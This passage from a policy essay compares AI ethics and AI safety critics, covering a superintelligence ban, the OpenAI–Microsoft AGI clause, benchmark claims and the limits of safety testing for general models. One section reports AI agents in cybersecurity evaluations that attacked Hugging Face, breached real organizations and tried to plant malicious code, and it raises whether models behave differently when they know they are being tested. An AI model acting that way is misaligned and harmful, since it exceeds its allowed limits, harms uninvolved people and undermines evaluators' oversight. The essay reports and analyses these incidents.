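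The signatories did not all understand the proposed prohibition on superintelligence in the same way. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt said that when big companies talk about superintelligence, they mean AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes money from ads. He was describing products that people could already use and that the prohibition would not cover. These differences fit what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call an "illusion of consensus".

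Few prominent signatories came from AI ethics, though Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on the subject, was one. The institute's announcement mentions none of the four researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", but they may not have been asked to sign. Four weeks later Gebru wrote on X that utopian and dystopian stories about "non-existent" superintelligence are marketing that companies like to push, according to Blockchain.News' *Timnit Gebru Slams AI 'Superintelligence' Marketing* (2025). She may not have been referring to the statement, but her view had evidently not changed much since 2023.

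### The Pro-Human coalition

In March 2026, after several workshops and a meeting in New Orleans, the institute and its allies issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles that covers much more than superintelligence. One principle repeats the 2025 prohibition. Others call for off-switches on powerful systems, legal liability for developers, labels on AI-generated content, a ban on AI monopolies, and tests of whether chatbots make users more suicidal.

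Labor unions endorsed it, including the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, as did the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. Bannon, Rice and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader signed as individuals, as did Mark Gubrud, who first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence". Globaia, which publishes the illustrated guide to Gebru and Torres's paper, and Effective Altruism Estonia, which belongs to one of the seven movements the paper attacks, are on the same list.

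Some of that paper's themes had spread to conservatives. In *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, Hardin (2026) quotes Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, who accused Silicon Valley of a "transhumanist project" to supplant people and their families. The coalition's declaration has a preamble, drafted by the Future of Life Institute, that criticizes an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. In 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their "Stochastic Parrots" coauthors said that the Future of Life Institute was generally aligned with such a vision.

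The declaration's clearest link to the ethics critics is Meredith Whittaker, who endorsed it. She runs the Signal Foundation and earlier co-founded AI Now. But as of May 2026, the list of endorsers did not include AI Now, DAIR or any of the four authors. The declaration's contents may partly explain their absence. The coalition adopted the authors' 2023 demands for labels and liability, but not their demand that companies disclose their training data. It does want people to be able to delete their personal data from training sets. None of the 33 principles deals with discrimination, the treatment of data workers or energy use.

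On September 15, 2026, the institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington to press Congress to act faster. Nearly 300 people attended, including religious leaders and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots (NPR, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, 2026). Senator Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and asked Trump to negotiate a pause with China. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and remove Chinese nationals from US laboratories. The speakers mostly agreed that the country needed stronger safeguards, but not on what they should be (Curi, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, 2026).

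The coalition became less united once there was a bill to consider. The Alliance for Secure AI had endorsed the declaration, including its prohibition on superintelligence. When Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented their ban a week after the assembly, the group's head praised them for taking the problem seriously but said he preferred "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

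### Five disagreements

Neither camp is uniform, but most of their members would give roughly these answers.

| Question | Ethics critics | Safety critics |
|---|---|---|
| Is AGI possible soon? | Many doubt it, or think the term is too vague for the question to have an answer | Yes, perhaps within a few years |
| What is the main harm? | Exploitation, discrimination and concentrated power, all happening now | Loss of control over AI, possibly leading to human extinction |
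| Who is harmed? | Mostly people who already have little power | Everyone |
| What should developers build? | Systems for stated tasks, with documented data | Tools that people can control, some of them fairly general |
| Who should decide? | The people most affected, with regulators to hold companies to it | The public and scientists, through national laws and treaties |

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive matter much more to the safety critics than to the ethics critics. If AGI were a century away, the safety critics would lose their case for an urgent ban, but the ethics critics could still object to the Kenyan contractors' low wages. If it were two years away, the ethics critics would have to admit that they had misjudged the technology, but most of their complaints would still apply, because whoever owned AGI would presumably have even more power.

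The dispute over who is harmed is partly about priorities. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". A safety critic could answer that extinction would also kill the people she is worried about. That answer would persuade only someone who already thinks the danger is substantial, so the two sides soon return to arguing about how likely extinction is.

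The four authors also claimed that talk of an apocalypse distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in 2025 with survey experiments on more than 10,000 people. Those who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is fairly good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't show whether legislators, who have limited time, neglect one problem when they take up the other.

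### A ban that leaves chatbots alone

A policy that satisfies only one camp tests the alliance better than a list of principles does. Miotti's group, ControlAI, has drafted a US bill that would satisfy only the safety critics. As Miotti describes it in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, the bill would prohibit superintelligence while letting other AI development continue "for defence and competitiveness". If Congress passed it and did nothing else, companies could still sell chatbots and build data centers, and the Pentagon could continue automating.

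Miotti would be pleased, though he would still want other countries to join. Aguirre would probably support the bill but think it too weak, because a company could build full AGI and stop just short of superintelligence.

The bill would address almost none of the concerns in the 2023 reply. If superintelligence is a fantasy, Congress would be banning something no company could build anyway. The ethics critics might even consider the bill harmful, because legislators would be endorsing the industry's grandest claims about its products and could then tell voters that they had dealt with AI. The bill might help these critics slightly if regulators enforced it by capping the computation used to train a model, which would remove one reason to build larger data centers. But companies could fill the same buildings with computers running smaller models.

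If Congress required companies to publish their training data and pay data workers properly, and barred welfare offices from using automated fraud scores, the ethics critics would have won a good deal of what they want. Aguirre and Miotti would have little reason to oppose such a law, but a company could obey all of it and still train a superintelligence.

Supporting the other side's proposal is harder for ethics critics than for safety critics. A safety critic can support the disclosure law as useful but insufficient, while an ethics critic who supports the superintelligence ban has to accept, or at least tolerate, a story about AI that she thinks is false and that helps the companies. This may be why the safety side has done most of the coalition building and why so few leading ethics critics have joined the coalitions.

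Each camp would probably want some rules, such as openness about government reviews, even if the other camp did not exist, so agreement on those rules would be more than tactical. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House in September 2026 to publish its voluntary framework for AI security. Someone worried about extinction and someone worried about discrimination could both use that document to check what the government was looking for.

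Both camps also demand liability, but they could easily disagree about the details. Aguirre's strict liability would generally not reach narrow, passive systems, such as a program that scores welfare claims or the face classifiers that Gebru and Buolamwini studied. Someone harmed by either would still have to prove that the company was at fault. The coalition's declaration has no such exception and would make developers and deployers liable for defects in any AI system, so on this point it would serve the ethics critics better than Aguirre's own plan.

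## What claims about AGI do for companies and governments

Many ethics critics won't support a ban on superintelligence because they think talk of such systems helps the companies that sell AI. The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a goal that large and vague can justify almost any expense or harm. People who promise that AGI will fix a social problem can say that the machine will work out how, while those who made such promises about earlier technologies had to explain how it would be done.

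The journalist Karen Hao makes a related argument in *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI. She compares the leading AI companies, which take people's data and work in the name of AGI, to colonial empires, which took land and labor in the name of a civilizing mission. Hao accepts that OpenAI's founders may have been sincere at first, but she thinks the mission became a way to attract talent and money and to brush aside rules and dissent. She thinks it works partly because OpenAI's leaders can keep reinterpreting it.

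### Four uses of the promise

Companies use claims about AGI to raise capital. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI had no commercial product. Fortune (2019) reported that Altman publicly said creating AGI would be the most important technological development in human history. OpenAI said that it needed a lot of money for computing power and that building a product would change its focus, so it would license some "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft instead. Microsoft also had an ordinary business reason to invest, because it gained a large cloud computing customer.

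Claims about AGI can also excuse financial losses and environmental harm. Two months before the Microsoft deal, Altman told an audience in San Francisco that OpenAI had no idea how it would make money. It had promised investors that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. When people laughed, he said he really believed it. AI Now cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed the climate harm from data centers by arguing that people aren't organized to solve climate change and AGI has the best chance of doing it, which nobody can check until after the emissions have happened.

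The third use of claims about AGI is to seek government support. In January 2025 Altman joined President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centers. He said it would allow AGI to be built in the United States, and that the companies couldn't do it without the president. The money was private, but Trump promised to use emergency declarations to help the project get electricity.

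Two months later, OpenAI made the clearest attempt to postpone regulation. In its proposals for the administration's AI policy, it wrote that American companies were approaching AGI while China was determined to overtake them, and it asked for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. The tactic had limited success, as the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill.

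These cases show that companies used claims about AGI, but not how much difference the claims made. Trump wanted data centers for several reasons, including jobs and competition with China, and might have offered the same help to a company that never mentioned AGI. AI Now's argument is strongest for the 2019 investment, when OpenAI had little else to offer investors. It gets weaker as OpenAI's revenue grows, because investors can value the business without believing in AGI.

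### The AGI clause

OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft gave Microsoft commercial rights only to technology that came before AGI, and let OpenAI's nonprofit board decide when the company had reached it. The contract, which became public in 2026 during Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported Musk's testimony that, in early discussions, OpenAI's for-profit arm was also supposed to disappear once someone had "figured out" AGI, though as the plaintiff he had an interest in saying so.

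The clause let OpenAI take Microsoft's money and still assure its staff and the public that no investor would own AGI. It also gave OpenAI a threat to use in negotiations, since OpenAI's board could cut Microsoft off. Microsoft naturally preferred a definition of AGI that would be hard to meet.

OpenAI and Microsoft's 2023 agreement set a financial threshold for AGI of $100 billion in profit. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes The Information's report that this was roughly the maximum profit to which OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the target as an addition to the older definition, and notes that OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

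The figure makes more sense as a repayment term than as a measure of intelligence. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on its OpenAI investment, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Under the profit test, OpenAI couldn't end Microsoft's rights until it had technology valuable enough to pay Microsoft back. An investor could reasonably want that, but a very profitable system for placing advertisements could pass the test.

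On October 28, OpenAI (2025) announced new terms with Microsoft. If OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if they were AGI, so it would no longer lose the rights it had most feared losing if OpenAI made the declaration. The following February, the two companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. They then dropped AGI from the terms. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap.

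| Agreement | Test for AGI | What would end if OpenAI met it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board decides that a system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's later technology |
| 2023, as reported | The 2019 definition, plus the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | The same rights, though one source said Microsoft would keep anything OpenAI developed by 2030 |
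| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it | Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, its access to confidential research methods, and its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud |
| April 2026 | None announced | Nothing |

Under the October terms, OpenAI had good reason to declare AGI. It was paying Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). If it took in $50 billion a year, a verified declaration would eventually save it $10 billion a year. But the panel would first have had to agree, and OpenAI made no declaration. After the April amendment, OpenAI's leaders could call a model AGI without the panel's agreement, and doing so would neither gain nor lose them anything under the contract.

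### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, left users to decide for themselves, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He also said that AGI had arrived in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once predicted (Fortune, 2026). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". M.G. Siegler concluded in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that AGI had become a marketing term.

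The main evidence OpenAI offered for GPT-6 Astra's general ability was its score on ARC-AGI-3, the latest of the benchmarks Chollet began. The benchmark consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of them. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score as 99.9 percent. ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, published both that score and a much lower one, 62.7 percent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

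The two test setups differ in what information the model keeps. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the second setup, it keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses OpenAI's own method of condensing long histories. Astra scored from 17.5 to 62.7 percent in the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning it did, and above 96 percent at every reasoning setting in the second.

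OpenAI had a reasonable case for using the higher figure, because ARC Prize measured it and a model's memory features are part of what customers pay for. But ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare companies, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with the 30.16 percent that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored in July would greatly overstate OpenAI's lead. Under the standard setup, Astra still scored about twice as high as Opus 5.

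ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". This was consistent with what it had said when it released the benchmark, that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of what people do. ARC Prize admitted it had wrongly expected AI to need more moves than people even after learning to solve the games. In the setup with OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96 percent of levels.

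By late November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored above 97 percent on the benchmark, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, so it no longer separated the leaders. It had never tested models against the definition in OpenAI's charter, which is about economically valuable work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that the launch didn't include results from OpenAI's own benchmark for that kind of work. Brockman's claim may be right under some definition, but he didn't commit to one, so nobody could show that he was wrong.

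### "Super intelligence" in US documents

Governments can also change what a word means. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their official communications, websites, reports and policy documents. The new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so a program that flags suspicious tax returns would count as super intelligence.

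Trump explained the name change in terms of image. TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'* reports that he told the UN General Assembly the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", and that he had asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior". In the order, he wrote that the new name better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Readers can't learn what a system does from a name that covers its promise as well as its performance.

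Trump's order does not change statutes for now, but it directs his science adviser to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days. The term will cause confusion until Congress settles on a definition. Sanders and Casar had proposed their ban on superintelligence a week before the order, which uses nearly the same word for software the executive branch already runs. Opponents of a ban could tell voters that it would shut down useful government services. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) noted that the leading models were still nowhere near what experts mean by the term.

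### Sincere and useful

The strongest evidence against a purely cynical reading is that some of these people said the same things before they had AGI companies to promote. In June 2015, shortly before OpenAI was founded, Altman emailed Musk a five-part plan for a laboratory that would create the first general AI and treat safety as a basic requirement. The Verge (2026) lists the exchange among the exhibits from Musk's lawsuit. Legg predicted human-level AI for around 2028 in a 2009 blog post, the year before he helped found DeepMind.

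Companies have also said and done things against their commercial interests. OpenAI delayed Astra to add safety tests, and admitted at the launch that the model was harder to monitor than earlier ones. Anthropic delayed its next model too. AI Now would answer that warnings advertise a product's power, and OpenAI did get a great deal of attention in early 2019 by withholding its strongest text generator as too dangerous to release. But fear seems like a poor way to sell AI in 2026. Tom's Hardware cites a poll in which 79 percent of Americans put AI safety ahead of having the most advanced models. Anthropic reportedly listed "existential risk to humanity" in the prospectus for its stock offering, but this is weaker evidence of sincerity than it appears, because companies list risks there partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

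The systems also improved, which weakens AI Now's argument. In 2025 it wrote that there was "little proof, beyond speculation" of how big the next advance would be, and cited a survey in which 76 percent of nearly 500 researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The researchers may still be right, since developers have changed their methods as well as their scale. But AI Now's phrase "the shallowness of today's AI models" is a much less convincing description of models that solve unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people. Investors who believed the claim about AGI also helped make it more plausible by paying for the computers that trained the better models.

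People can sincerely believe that AGI is coming and still use the claim to their advantage. Altman apparently meant it when he promised to ask a future AGI for a business plan, but the promise also excused him from having one. Founders who truly expect AGI will usually persuade investors and recruits better than founders who are pretending, so an industry that rewards the claim will end up with many founders who believe it. The industry can reward the belief without anyone lying, and whether or not it is true.

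One way to distinguish sincere claims about AGI from strategic ones is to check whether they change with the audience while the technology stays the same. If a company's leaders told investors that AGI was two years away and told regulators in the same month that it was distant and speculative, they would be choosing the forecast for its effect. Private records are better evidence than speeches, and the lawsuit has made some of them public. The timing of Brockman's announcement is weak evidence of motive. He made it only after the AGI clause had ended and the announcement no longer had legal consequences, but Astra was also a much stronger model than any OpenAI had released before April.

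Another test is whether a company will commit in advance to a definition and a date, let outsiders do the measuring, and accept a penalty if it is wrong. The October 2025 contract came close, with an outside panel and billions of dollars at stake, but the two companies gave it up after six months. They said they wanted simplicity and predictability. That is believable, because few businesses would want their largest contract to depend on a term with no agreed definition.

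## Whether a general-purpose system can be tested for safety

A claim that a system is safe should be specific enough for outsiders to check. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can check such a claim about a system without a stated purpose. Their argument relies on safety engineering, the discipline that finds and controls hazards in aircraft, power plants and medical devices. According to *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), the discipline took shape around the Second World War, when military operators recognized that many accidents came from avoidable design flaws.

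### How engineers test a bounded system

Engineers start by stating the operating envelope, the conditions the system is designed for. If they design a self-driving car for highways in clear weather, its record there is weak evidence that it would be safe on city streets in snow. Next they list the hazards, conditions that could lead to harm, and estimate the risk of each from its probability and severity. Someone, preferably a regulator, decides how much risk is tolerable. The engineers add safeguards until the system meets that limit, test it under the stated conditions, and keep monitoring it once people use it.

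Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on systems from drones to nuclear plants, wants AI developers to follow this procedure. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Khlaaf criticizes developers for often treating a system as safe if it does what they intended. In safety engineering, intended behavior can itself be a hazard. For example, a fraud detector might flag exactly the welfare claims its buyer wanted flagged and still leave families without money.

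Engineers have several methods for finding hazards. In failure mode and effects analysis, they go through a system part by part, work out how each could fail, and rank the failures by how severe, how likely and how hard to detect they are. In system theoretic process analysis, they study how people and machines control one another, because an accident can happen even when every part works. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of AI at six companies, and concluded that both methods could give this work a useful structure but would be hard to fit into such a fast-moving industry. Khlaaf is more skeptical of failure mode and effects analysis because it was made for hardware, which wears out at measurable rates, whereas software fails because of its design.

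### A worked example

IDx-DR is a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested it on 900 people at ten primary care sites. Abràmoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR. The US Food and Drug Administration then authorized the program to detect more-than-mild retinopathy without requiring a doctor to check the result. The authorization covers adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

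The two obvious hazards are that the program misses a sick patient and that it refers a healthy one. Before the trial, the researchers set targets of flagging more than 85 percent of patients with the disease (sensitivity) and clearing more than 82.5 percent of those without it (specificity). The program flagged 173 of 198 patients with the disease and cleared 556 of 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2 percent and its specificity was 90.7 percent. It met both targets, but the 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so its true sensitivity could be below the target.

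The trial also shows how hard it is to support a claim about rare failures. The program caught all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease. But a program that misses 17 percent of such patients would still have about a 5 percent chance of catching all 16, since (1 − 0.17)¹⁶ ≈ 0.05. With 95 percent confidence, testers can therefore rule out only miss rates above about 17 percent.

Showing that a failure rate is below a small value *p* takes roughly 3/*p* cases without a failure. To show that the program misses fewer than 1 in 100 patients with advanced disease, it would have to be tested on 299 of them without a miss, or 473 with one miss. Since 16 of the 819 patients in the main analysis had advanced disease, finding 299 would mean testing about 15,000 people. Showing that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 would take 2,995 advanced cases without a miss. The automatic landing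 system that Lighthill admired had to fail less than once in ten million landings, and showing this by testing alone would take about 30 million landings without a failure.

Engineers get around this for landing systems by also analyzing the design. They can do much less of that with a neural network because, as Khlaaf points out, its design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. They therefore have to rely more on testing. The arithmetic is valid only if the test cases are like a random sample of the cases that will arise in use, which is why the operating envelope matters so much.

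### When a narrow system fails

An almost identical version of IDx-DR had caught 97 percent of cases in the laboratory, about ten points more than in the trial. It did worse still at a German diabetes hospital. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program gave a result for only 555 of 875 patients. For the rest, staff couldn't get a photograph or the program rejected the ones they took. When it did give a result, its grade matched an eye doctor's examination 54.2 percent of the time. It overstated the disease in 41 percent of these patients and understated it in 4.8 percent.

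The gap is partly due to the German study's harder test, which compared four grades of severity, while the US trial only tested whether a patient had more than mild disease. Patients in the German study were also as young as 8 and did not get drops to widen their pupils, and staff could not retake a photograph that the program had rejected. In the US trial, nearly a quarter of patients needed the drops, and about a third needed more than one attempt. Hunfeld and colleagues still considered the program useful for preliminary checks because most of its errors were on the cautious side.

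As with Epic's sepsis program, a defined task didn't prevent the failure but made it easier to explain, because anyone can compare the hospital's conditions with those of the trial. The FDA asks for much of the information needed for such a comparison. Its draft guide for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers device description, risk assessment, validation and monitoring after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency had authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, apparently none of them generative. Most reached the market because the FDA judged them substantially equivalent to a product already on sale, which often requires less evidence than IDx-DR's trial provided.

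### What a general model lacks

Testers of a general-purpose model don't know which inputs to sample. Suppose a company checks three million past conversations and finds no serious failure. If those conversations were typical, it could claim a failure rate below one in a million. But with a billion conversations a week, there could still be up to 1,000 serious failures weekly. Users may also ask for different things next year, and the sample doesn't represent people who deliberately search for inputs that make the model misbehave.

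The hazards are just as hard to list. The same wrong answer about a chemical might lose a student a mark or lead to a factory worker being poisoned. Khlaaf sorts possible uses into 17 fields, from conservation to finance, and says the consequences of a failure have to be worked out separately for each use. She says evaluating general models is "intractable" without an operating envelope. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no certificate for vehicles in general.

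Companies usually report benchmark scores instead. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares "general" benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to hold everything in the world. The museum has a room for carrots and another for things that can tickle you, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outdoors. The paper's two main examples are ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. Researchers treated high scores on these as progress toward general vision or language understanding, but the tasks were largely the ones that happened to be available.

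This problem is called weak construct validity, which means that a test doesn't measure what people say it measures. Shared tests worked well for speech recognition in the 1980s because they resembled the job. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful but object to calling them general. It is reasonable to think that a model that does well on hundreds of unrelated tests will probably do well on others, but this doesn't help much with safety, since a serious harm can come from one unusual request that no benchmark includes.

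Newer tests have a similar problem. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) argues that benchmarks may measure test-taking skill rather than the professional competence buyers want, and that they miss much of what agents do at work, such as using several tools in sequence or deciding with incomplete information. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 also show how much a result can depend on the software around the model, which customers may set up differently.

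Even a reliable model wouldn't be enough to ensure safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Better tests would not have prevented accidents of this kind, because people already knew about the hazards and their organizations failed to act.

### How developers test general models anyway

Developers and governments do test general models, mostly by looking for particular dangers.

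| Method | What testers do | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Give the model dangerous tasks and see if it can do them | The model probably can't do these tasks with the tools it had | Whether better tools, instructions or further training would change that |
| Red-teaming | Try to provoke harmful behavior | The attacks they tried don't work | Attacks they didn't think of |
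| Staged release | Let a few people use the model, then more | Common failures are tolerably rare among those users | Rare disasters, and harm before release |
| Safety case | Write out a claim about safety, with evidence and reasoning | The claim, if the evidence is sound | Dangers that the claim doesn't cover |

Capability evaluation is the best answer to the problem of unlimited uses. If a model can't help anyone make a nerve agent, testers don't need to know who will ask or why. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has worked on safety cases built on such "inability" arguments. But a model may fail a test only because the testers didn't find the right way to ask, and the argument no longer applies once a model gains the ability. The developer then has to rely on safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, and whether these work depends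 on what users do.

An essay on AI risk management from the Knight First Amendment Institute criticizes these arguments for assuming that harm comes from the model. Long conversations with a chatbot, for example, can weaken its safety training in ways that a test with short prompts would miss. The essay says evaluations of models are "insufficient, on their own", and recommends that organizations using AI assess the risks of each use. The case for testing models directly, according to the essay, is that a fix made during training or before release can reduce misuse in many products at once.

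In *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, Khlaaf told a US government agency that auditors should check specific claims and use benchmarks only as evidence for them. Safety cases already work this way in other fields. For example, the FDA requires them from makers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's body. A developer can make a safety case for the claim that a model won't help build a nerve agent, but "this model is safe" is too vague a claim to support this way.

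Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general model, and she thinks it would be unproductive to insist on evaluating the model for every conceivable task first. So someone can accept nearly all of her argument without wanting to abandon general models. A hospital could limit a general model to drafting discharge letters, list the ways a letter could hurt a patient, and have doctors check a random sample of drafts. The arithmetic from the eye trial would apply again. In March 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status, which is not an authorization, to RecovryAI's generative program for patients, so the agency may soon have to decide what evidence such a product needs.

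The hospital's test would still leave some gaps. The model keeps its other abilities, which a strange or malicious input might bring out. Its developer may also replace it with a new version. Under its rules, the FDA assumes that a device stays largely the same after review, although manufacturers can now get certain changes approved in advance. Testing each use separately also doesn't cover a chatbot that a company offers to everyone for any purpose, or the company's own use of the model in its laboratory. Gebru and Torres's point about testing is therefore strong against the all-purpose chatbot and much weaker against a general model that people use only for tasks they have tested it on.

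### Agents that acted outside the test

Testing itself caused several incidents in 2026. About 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, according to an August report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. Harmful software from one of those models ran on 15 systems. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

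AISI had its own incident while running a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of a security alert on July 28 and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

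Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, or about one in five, but that is not a reliable estimate of the model's failure rate. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity, and some later agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of its sandboxes, as Scientific American noted. The institute had also switched off the filters that companies use against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task.

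That mistake doesn't explain all the misbehavior, since agents also misbehaved in some runs with the right instructions. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed to be told. In safety engineering terms, experienced testers had missed a hazard. AISI has responded with ordinary engineering measures, including live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, and these might well have prevented the incident. But it found the problem through general security monitoring, after the agents had acted, and it says only human vigilance prevented worse results in several cases.

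AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real. If they thought the whole exercise was fictional, the results may exaggerate how badly they would behave in real use. But if models can tell a test from real use, one that behaves well in a test might not behave well once deployed.

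## Energy, labor and data costs of scaling

Nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to take part in the evaluation that led OpenAI's agents to attack the company. Ethics critics think the pursuit of general AI also harms many other people without their consent, including residents near data centers, contract workers and authors. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, Gebru said that people who try to build a "machine god" end up "stealing data, killing the environment, exploiting labor".

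These costs are an argument against generality only if people could have avoided them by building narrower systems. Otherwise, the problem may be the size of the models, or laws that let companies pass the costs on to others.

### The origin of the argument

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimates the total energy used to train several language models from samples of processors' power draw during training and published training times. It adds 58 percent for cooling and other overhead, and assumes emissions of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the US average.

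The paper became famous for its estimate that an automated search for a better translation model had emitted 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide, about five times what an average car emits over its lifetime. Training one large model of the same type without the search emitted an estimated 192 pounds. People often quoted the larger number as the emissions from training a language model. It was also much too high for the search itself. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, which had run the search, put its emissions at about 1/88 of that estimate.

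Strubell and colleagues also argued that the cost of computing was unfair to academic researchers. The search improved the best translation score by 0.1 points and would have cost at least $150,000 in rented computing, which few universities could afford. They wanted governments to fund shared computers for academics.

Translation is a fairly narrow task, so this complaint was about size and wasteful experiments. "Stochastic Parrots" asked whether people in the Maldives, which rising seas may cover by 2100, should bear the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi, their language. No single model measurably affects the sea level, so the answer depends on how much energy the whole industry uses.

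### Task-specific and multi-purpose models

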